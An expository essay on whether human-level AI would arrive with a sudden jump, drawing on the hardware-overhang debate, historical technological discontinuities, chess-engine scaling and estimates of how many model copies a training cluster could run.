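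A late insight doesn't need idle machines if it can take over machines that are doing inferior work. I think this part of the overhang argument holds up best. Under the heading "one algorithm", AI Impacts allows that intelligence may be simple enough for somebody to discover more or less in one go. The group considers this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps.

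Yudkowsky thinks an AI with, say, 19 of 20 critical insights may have much less than 95% of the ability of one with all 20. He adds that once somebody has a design that works like a brain, they could use a hundred times as many processors to build one a hundred times as large.

Developers have a strong incentive to look for such methods early. On a $50 billion annual budget, a 10% saving is worth $5 billion a year, so they will usually have adopted partial improvements before anyone finds the tenfold one. But there may be no partial improvements to find. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the longer discussion, objected that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts nobody has discovered. If the final insight yields no savings until it is complete, companies could search hard for years and still find it all at once.

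The new method might also require a fresh training run, which would delay the gain by some months. Rivals could copy the idea in that time, but if they all trained and released their systems together, the world would still see a high start.

### Work the predecessor can't do

The 5% example measures the earlier system by how much of the new system's work it does. Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano is that 95% of the technology needn't bring 95% of the impact, or even 10%. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they have nowhere near a tenth of the human impact on the world. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions.

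Christiano calls the chimpanzee comparison the best argument on the other side, but he replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, whereas developers do try to make each AI system useful. The AI counterpart of the chimpanzee would therefore be much more capable of valuable work than a chimpanzee is.

Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies tells us much. He said a first prototype's impact depends on how it physically works, not on human ideas of impact. If AI goes in one year from being unable to reason like a scientist to being able to, forecasters should ask what scientific reasoning can do, and spend little time on comparisons with the first steam engine. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's safety plan, started with about a 5% chance of a large jump. He would raise it for something like nuclear weapons, which rested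 on entirely new physics, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He said nobody would expect anything special on the day ordinary bombs first became large enough to demolish a football stadium. So the disagreement is largely about whether human-level AI is a larger version of today's AI or a different kind of thing.

On long tasks, an AI system can do far worse than its successor even if their designs are similar. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and each generation of AI makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

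| Mistakes per step | Jobs completed | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | – |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | About 150 times |
| 1 in 400 | 8% | 12 times |
| 1 in 800 | 29% | 3.5 times |
| 1 in 1,600 | 54% | 1.9 times |

Each generation brings the same technical improvement, but the gain in completed jobs ranges from twofold to 150-fold. The largest gains come while the system still completes almost no jobs. Once it completes a good share of them, each generation multiplies output by only two to four. So the 5% figure is too reassuring for long work, but a thousandfold leap would still need far more than one ordinary generation's improvement.

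The example is harsh on the weaker system because it assumes that nobody catches mistakes. People can check and fix its work, which lets it do some long jobs before it can do them alone. Christiano similarly argues that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will have been adding only modestly to its output, so their departure won't suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how AI displaced people in Go.

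### Holding training back

If the first human-level AI would arrive only a little above earlier systems because developers use new hardware as it becomes available, stopping them for a while could widen the gap. OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. A passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion of the statement on the web forum LessWrong, adds that the safest combination is for AGI to come soon and take off slowly. One reason given is that an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang".

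One commenter there thought this was backwards, because if AGI comes very soon, companies will not yet have built or spent as much as they could, so they could still expand quickly afterwards. Another said OpenAI probably meant that after ten years without work on AGI, hardware might have improved so much that a small cluster could run it. Both can be true, because the first point is about how much more companies could spend on compute and the second is about how much compute the money buys.

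In its statement, OpenAI also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If chip factories kept producing at full speed during such a limit, they would create the surplus of chips that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for hurrying in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and these could soon make it possible to run a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They argue that there is plenty of room for such savings because a modern data centre uses as much electricity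 as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also note that if building AI takes more compute than running it, hardware will be free to run many copies when training ends.

Their first point is about what happens after the entry, and it doesn't make the entry higher. The second is the train-versus-test argument, so the size of the gain again depends on what the predecessor was already doing. They would reject hurrying without either point, because they think that even with smooth progress, building smarter systems as fast as possible does nothing to solve the problem of making AI care about what its designers intend. They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, undercut his own argument when he rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair reason to doubt how much the argument ever influenced OpenAI, but it doesn't affect whether surplus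 hardware would raise the entry.

### How much would a pause add?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The total roughly quadrupled each year, although the last figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 million.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training, the reinforcement-learning runs meant for deployed models, for two weeks. If compute quadruples every year, it grows by about 5% in two weeks (4^(2/52) ≈ 1.05). Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the next step in training starts with about 5% more than it otherwise would have.

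A year-long pause would be very different, provided that the company keeps buying chips. Most of OpenAI's growth in compute came from a larger fleet. The power it used roughly tripled each year, while compute per watt rose by only about a third. If a pause stopped the fleet from growing, and OpenAI only replaced old chips with better ones on the same power supply, far less compute would accumulate.

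| Length of pause | Compute if buying continues | If only the chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Six months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| One year | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Three years | 64 times | 2.4 times |

A developer that started a larger training run every six months would normally double its compute each time. If it skipped two runs but kept buying hardware, its next run would use eight times as much compute as its last, which equals three ordinary increases.

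A long ban on training better models might well slow chip purchases, since investors pay for chips partly because they expect those models. The chips already bought wouldn't sit idle either. OpenAI serves around a billion users and could give them the extra capacity during a pause, but it would have to take some of it back when training resumed.

The extra compute also may not produce an equally large gain in ability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes training catches up with where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it progresses at the old rate from where it stopped, so the pause only delays everything. The actual outcome should fall somewhere between the two. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better after one of 10^27. New models also bring in revenue, data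 and skilled staff, which a paused developer would have to do without. Research on better methods might continue, but according to the post, staff and money probably would not shift easily from larger runs to better algorithms.

Other technologies offer little guidance. One case in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* is warships, whose construction the great powers limited by treaty between the world wars. Total tonnage seems to have caught up afterwards for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

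A forum post, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, argues that people who raise this problem often don't say whether the later catch-up would make a pause harmful on balance or just less helpful than its supporters hope. The post treats a recent shortage of AI chips as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. A commenter thought a shortage pointed the other way, and calculated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after three years, assuming three new generations of chips in that time, each four times as good as the last. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a dollar would buy 2.8 times as much.

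The form of the restriction also matters. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes room for growth in investment, hardware and software, and finds that pausing software improvements could greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff if AGI is near. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a policy that makes compute more expensive leaves no stock of cheap chips. Even a cap on training runs causes a jump only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A cap that rises a little each year would let developers start using the hardware in steps, with a new model to study at each step.

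## What past technologies and game-playing programs show

Christiano argues that technological progress has generally been smooth, while Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers and nuclear reactors. A few hand-picked cases can support almost any view, but AI Impacts has collected several dozen, and researchers have also measured the performance of game-playing programs for decades.

### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

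AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, conversations, and searches of Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers followed no formal procedure, but they favoured likely jumps and cases with easily found data. In late 2019 they had yet to investigate, or finish investigating, about fifty of the suggestions.

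They normally extended each earlier trend as either a straight line or steady percentage growth. The measured size of a jump depends heavily on that assumption. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the British warships used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, and extending that accelerating curve instead reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

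Across the 38 trends, AI Impacts (2015) counted 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them longer than a century. Only 14 of those 39 stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and Grace traced them to ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
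| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
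| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten cases involve getting something across the Atlantic, so fewer than ten are independent. Several of the others involve technologies that were not much use. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a smaller target.

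The telegraph shows how choosing a measure afterwards can affect whether progress looks sudden. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and it failed after about a month. A ship was faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found two thousand years of progress when it timed a 140-character message, but it would have found none if it had timed a long newspaper article. People remember an invention for what it did best, so they often think of the measure most likely to have jumped.

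Some of the most celebrated inventions are hardly visible in historical trends. Penicillin seems to have been not much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though far less unpleasant to take, and American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before penicillin was widely used. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have put cotton processing 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin.

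AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for technologies that become important to start with larger jumps, but it didn't search for one specifically, so this is weak evidence. Six of its trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Three others tracked value after costs and had no jumps, though such data are hard to find.

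### Progress that nobody was counting

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner, although aeroplanes hadn't suddenly improved. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes flew faster and farther, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the whole way without stopping. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all their gains in speed at once.

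Physics made a jump in missile speed almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any missile that could make the trip in the 1950s would therefore beat the aeroplane's speed record by a margin equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points out that someone who had watched the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted this.

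These two cases come closest to the idea of starting high, and neither needs a surplus of hardware or a sudden insight. Such a jump can happen when a task requires a strict minimum of one quality while another quality keeps improving. This may well be true of AI. Suppose employers won't let a system work unsupervised until it makes very few mistakes, and its speed keeps rising in the meantime. The first system they accept could then be much faster than the person it replaces. This would look like a jump to employers who had looked only at unsupervised work, even though the developer had seen just another small improvement in reliability.

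New technologies also often change the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes came with a jump. She warns that the count was quick and should be checked. The first of the new ceramic superconductors, discovered in 1986, was only modestly better than the record. The big jump came a year later, and the record temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. If the pattern is real, a high start would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

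### Nuclear weapons

In about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But the cost of an explosion of a given size apparently didn't fall, as AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* shows with these estimates, in roughly 2014 dollars:

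| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, building one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that the bomb he was carrying had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, so conventional bombs may have cost considerably more than the table shows.

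Energy per dollar may not be the right measure either. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) notes that a nuclear weapon needs only one plane, while conventional bombing needs many, and that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a city could therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of explosive energy didn't. She guesses that progress is generally smoother on measures people care about more, but thinks nuclear weapons could be an exception.

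Nuclear weapons are also the best historical parallel to the late software that Shulman and Sandberg worried about. Christiano expects smooth progress because somebody will usually build a worse version of a technology as soon as it is worth building. Nobody had that chance with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that they were already worth building when people discovered them. Only a few years before the first bomb, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible, but once governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national income.

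So an essential idea can arrive last, when everything else is ready. But AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosive power mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction and its threshold. A late insight in AI would have a comparable effect only if there were a similar gap between the new method and the old ones, and we can't infer from the history of explosives whether there is one.

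Even this famous jump was high on only one of the four quantities that matter for AI. Each bomb was very powerful, but the United States had apparently built only nine by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, and the energy they released was not cheap.

### Champion-level chess on an old home computer

Researchers can measure a hardware surplus directly in chess. Programs and people are both rated on the Elo scale, where a beginner scores about 800 and recent world champions about 2,850. Anyone can also run a modern program slowly enough to imitate an old machine.

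In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum writer called hippke tested how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would play at the speed of older hardware. Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. hippke ran 10,000 matches between it, slower versions of itself and some older programs, varying how many positions it could examine. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor available in 1994, three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. hippke concluded that modern algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

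A year later, hippke revised the dates in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The first version estimated the speed of old computers from general benchmarks, while the second used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors. This moved the date when a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Real programs on home computers reached that level in about 2006, still around ten years after the hardware was fast enough.

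The revised date is uncertain too. hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace of the games that set the baseline, it would examine about 140,000 positions per move. Stockfish scored 2,977 with roughly that many, so by this calculation a 1995 computer was already good enough. hippke says the speeds matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

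Ordinary computers could have played chess at champion level years before anyone knew how to program them to. If someone had obtained Stockfish 8 in 1997, anyone with a good home computer could soon have played an opponent as strong as Kasparov. The overhang argument predicts a similar high start for AI.

IBM built one very large machine. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, a blog post on the history of these machines. In one second, it examined over a thousand times as many positions as Stockfish needed for a whole move at Kasparov's level, though the comparison is rough because programs do different amounts of work on each position. IBM used hardware to make up for weaker software, so the first machine to beat the champion was a single, specialised system. It won only narrowly, and one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player.

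Champion-level play then reached home computers about nine years later, because processors got faster and programs steadily improved. The Swedish rating list for chess programs shows no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. It does show a smaller jump around 2008, but hippke thinks this comes from how the list works, because similar lists don't have it.

The surplus was therefore real but had no sudden effect, because nobody found ten years' worth of software improvements at once. The software may also have depended on the later hardware. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997. Christiano asked a related question in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. If newer programs are better partly because their developers designed them for faster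 machines, they should lose some of their advantage on slow ones. hippke found that the gap between newer and older programs does narrow on very old hardware.

Unlike Stockfish 8, today's leading AI systems are neural networks. When hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a neural network, slower hardware weakened it considerably more than it had weakened Stockfish. Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, which is a small difference compared with a hundredfold gain from better algorithms. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because some old machines couldn't run the network at all. It could also limit the number of AI copies.

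### From beginner to champion

In several games that AI Impacts has studied, programs usually took decades to go from ordinary human ability to surpassing every human player.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any person, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete program, in 1957, seems to have played like a beginner, and in 2006 the program Rybka passed the highest human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that draughts took about 38 years. For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates about 21 years from beginner to strong professional. The early dates are uncertain, and the one for chess comes from a graph by Moravec whose source AI Impacts couldn't find.

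Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross that range, but the most dramatic progress came at the end. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs had never beaten a professional in a fair game, and within six months one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. Progress can be slow across the human range as a whole and still be very fast at the end, especially if someone suddenly spends much more, as DeepMind did.

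Progress was faster still in image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs. This range is narrower than the one from beginner to world champion, but ImageNet is one of the few cases from the period when neural networks had begun to work well, so it may be a better guide to current AI than draughts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks there is no data on when programs reached the bottom of the human range, because researchers tested them only against experts.

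Each of these programs did one thing, whereas human-level AI has to be good at most kinds of intellectual work. By the time it meets that standard, it could start out far above people in some skills. If people had refused to call any program a champion until it could beat the best humans at both chess and Go, the first to qualify, in 2017, could have had a chess rating of about 3,500, some 600 points above the highest any person has reached. AI Impacts calls this the argument from uneven skills. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere.

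The group replies that people seldom have to replace a human worker all at once. They can use a machine for the parts of a job it does well, as chess players did long before 2017, so they benefit early from its best skills. But cars and chess programs are limited guides, because no earlier technology could do general intellectual work. Nobody therefore knows how much of the value would come only once one system could do nearly all of a job.

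### Technologies that stopped and started again

AI Impacts' count of jumps would miss a surplus that built up during a pause, because it leaves out the years since the last record. If progress stopped for a century and then caught up with its old trend in a day, the jump would be counted as zero.

An AI Impacts researcher therefore looked for catch-up growth separately, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. The search covered several hundred graphs from the group's own case studies and a database of costs and production. It found no good example of steady progress that was interrupted from outside and then returned rapidly to trend because some important input had improved in the meantime.

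The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put one in a car, the record rose quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. Few people had put much money into the record, and with more funding someone might have built a jet car earlier.

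Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then returned to its old trend, but no outside event had caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, while the fourth needed three that worked only together. It took longer to arrive than the others and brought a bigger improvement. This somewhat supports the idea that AI could stall and then leap if it needed several missing pieces at once, although the leap in cables only returned progress to the old trend.

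Lifting a ban doesn't seem to have produced a surge either. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall as far as they would have by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

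One commenter on the AI Impacts blog doubts that these cases apply to AI. Many technologies stop improving during a pause because research on them stops, but AI may depend mostly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper. The land speed record is the closest match, since a car's speed depends heavily on its engine, and jet engines kept improving. But they improved because air forces and airlines wanted them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. AI companies, by contrast, are among the main customers for the chips they depend on.

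## How many copies the first system's hardware could run

The chips that train a human-level model can run it as soon as training ends. Training a language model takes so much more computing than running one copy that a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the first day. This would be true even if the company had known how to write the software for years and had only been waiting for a big enough cluster.

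### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Suppose a company trains one on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. A person who read ten tokens a second without stopping would need about 47,500 years to read it all. The company's cluster has to process 1.7 million tokens a second, which is as fast as about 170,000 such readers combined.

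Producing a token takes about a third as much computing as learning from one. Most of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. To process each token in a "dense" transformer, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. That is two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOP to produce a token.

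In training, the computer does the same 2P of work to predict the next token. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about another 4P. Training therefore costs about 6P per token, or 6PD FLOP for D tokens. A cluster that finishes in t seconds performs 6PD/t FLOP per second, and dividing by 2P gives the rate at which it can produce text:

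tokens per second = (6PD / t) / 2P = 3D / t

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much computing for each token, but the cluster that trained it on the same text in the same time must also have been ten times as powerful. In the example, D is 15 trillion and t is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster can produce about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 520,000 copies that each write ten tokens a second.

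Training a model on more text in the same time takes more hardware, which can then run more copies of the model. *Counting AGIs*, a forum essay that compares several ways to estimate the number of copies, uses the rule of thumb that developers train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following this rule would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. The developer could then run ten times as many copies of it as the original hardware could run of the smaller model.

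Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula still roughly holds for them, because this reduces the compute needed for both training and running. It fits less well when a model also learns by attempting problems, since much of the training compute then goes into running copies of the half-trained model. The developer will then already have run a great many copies before training ends.

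### From copies to human-equivalents

The figure of 520,000 assumes that the chips are as efficient at writing as at training, which they usually aren't. In training, the computer already has the whole text, so it can process many tokens at once. When writing, it must finish each token before it starts the next.

It also assumes that a copy needs about as many tokens as a person. *Counting AGIs* gives human rates from 1.16 tokens a second, for typing, to 13.33, a generous allowance for everything someone writes, says and thinks. But AI models often generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, typically used 100,000 to one million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 278 tokens for each second of human work.

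Both corrections reduce the number considerably:

| Tokens per second of human work | Human-equivalents if writing is as efficient as training | If it is one fifth as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 520,000 | 104,000 |
| 28 | 190,000 | 38,000 |
| 278 | 19,000 | 3,800 |

The first human-level system may need even more tokens than this. Developers may be able to get human-level work out of a weaker model, by using a huge amount of compute on each task, before they can build a system that does the same work with little compute. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, making this argument. At first, he writes, "your AGI workforce will be smaller than your human one". The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued that this approach, called inference scaling, would mean fewer copies at the start. If the model in the example needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a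 person, its cluster could run the equivalent of only 520 people, or about 100 at one-fifth efficiency.

There is good reason to expect the first human-level system to run in few copies, because a developer willing to pay for long reasoning should reach human level before one that waits for an efficient system. But this holds only to the extent that extra reasoning can make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that AI models can't, however much compute the models use. If such a missing skill is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first system might need no more reasoning than its predecessor.

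### A million copies, if they fit in memory

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, made a similar estimate from real hardware. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of that size. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second, each chip can run 50 copies, and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million. devrandom, a pseudonymous writer, assumed that the same ratio would hold for a human-level model.

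Meta's cluster was very large for such a small model. It could produce 48 million tokens a second, nine times as many as the cluster in the earlier example. By the 3D/t formula, it would train the model on 15 trillion tokens in about eleven days. A developer with 24,000 chips would more likely train a bigger model for longer. The same chips would run about 210,000 copies of a model with 400 billion parameters, the size of another model Meta was training at the time.

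Jacob Cannell, replying to devrandom, objected that the number of copies is limited by memory rather than arithmetic. To write each token, a transformer uses everything in its context, including its instructions, the documents it has read and what it has written so far. Reprocessing all of this for every token would be very slow, so the computer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Copies on the same machine can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own cache because it is doing a different job, and the cache grows as the job goes on.

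Cannell thought human-level AI would probably need about 100 trillion parameters, to match the size of the brain. At that size, a million copies would take on the order of ten million chips, even if each copy's cache were only 1% as large as the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s.

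A shortage of memory also leaves processors idle. An H100 can do up to about 1,000 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Operators compensate by running many copies in step, so that all of them use each parameter the chip fetches. If each copy's cache fills a tenth of the memory, only about ten copies fit, and Cannell estimates that the processors then do about 1% of the work they could.

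Another commenter replied that writing uses the chips only about three to ten times less efficiently than reading, judging by what AI companies charge for each. Cannell answered that these prices reflect average requests, many of which need little context. He seems right that they are a poor guide, because a human-level worker would have to keep track of a large project for days, and its cache could be much bigger than a chatbot's. Better methods may shrink the cache, but devrandom's figure of 1.2 million is probably too high for copies doing long jobs.

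The count can still be large after accounting for memory. One estimate in *Counting AGIs* starts from GPT-4's speed on an H100, about 256 tokens a second, which includes the time the chip spends fetching data. It assumes that a model in 2030 will have 100 times as many parameters and run at a hundredth of the speed, and that a leading company will have the equivalent of 102 million H100s. If one person's work takes 13.33 tokens a second, that company could run about 20 million human-equivalents. The estimate doesn't allow for contexts much longer than GPT-4's, so Cannell's objection would reduce this number too.

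### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already deploy. It first used two methods to estimate how much text OpenAI's models produced each day.

One estimate started from the hardware. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. It assumed these chips did 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they were capable of, which gives around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so at two FLOP per parameter it needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On these figures, OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

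The other approach started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about four billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Epoch AI added a quarter for software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. This estimate looks plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month at about that time, or somewhat over 30 trillion a day.

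Epoch AI then needed to know how many tokens equal a day of human work, and again tried two approaches:

| Basis for comparison | Tokens in an eight-hour workday | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| People think at about 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long software task | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

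The software tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Together, the two approaches gave a median of seven million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much human work a token replaces. The amount also varies by task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would need to think through a translation, but far more than a person would need to fix a program.

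The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Nearly every job includes others, so the estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees. But if a human-level model had come out in late 2025 and needed the same compute per hour of work as GPT-5, OpenAI's hardware could have run about seven million human-equivalents at once. That is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only a fraction of one per cent of the world's workers. It is also hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies, so the model could have transformed AI research long before it had much effect on the wider economy.

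OpenAI's models were already doing this much work for customers, however, so a human-level model would have taken over from seven million narrower workers.

### The same chips, counted in brains

Older estimates divided the available compute by the compute needed to match a human brain. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. That is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains.

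The token method's median of seven million is about 60 times the 116,000 from the brain calculation. (Epoch AI gives the gap as around 500 times, but these figures give 60.) Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's digital worker does eight hours of work a day, while the brain in this calculation runs for 24. If each brain counted as three eight-hour workers, the 116,000 brains would do the work of about 350,000 people, and the gap would shrink to 20 times.

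The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5, running at ten tokens a second, uses one to six trillion FLOP per second, which is 170 to 1,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. GPT-5 also produces more tokens than a person would, which offsets some of this difference.

Tokens are the better measure for forecasting how many copies could run on the first day, because they come from existing software. But they may be misleading if human-level AI requires a much larger model than GPT-5. If it needed as much compute as Carlsmith estimates for the human brain, OpenAI's 2025 hardware would have supported hundreds of thousands of workers rather than millions.

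### Newer hardware and other people's chips

These figures are out of date. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would raise the median to about 11 million workers if nothing else in the calculation changed. Epoch AI expects the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would raise the median for OpenAI to more than 40 million workers by the end of the year.

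Newer models may be larger or reason for longer, so the number of workers may grow more slowly than the hardware. The post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems can do a human workday's worth of work with a few million to a few tens of millions of tokens. At 30 million tokens a day per worker, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would have been enough for only about 600,000 workers.

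A company could also run its model on rented hardware. A commenter under *Counting AGIs* argued that if only one company could replace highly skilled remote workers with AI, it could outbid everyone else for cloud computing because it would earn much more from each chip. It could use the profits to rent more chips until its copies ran on most of the world's AI hardware. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this would have meant about nine times as many chips as it already used. But the company would have to negotiate contracts and move customers off the machines, so most of this growth would come in the weeks and months after the first day.

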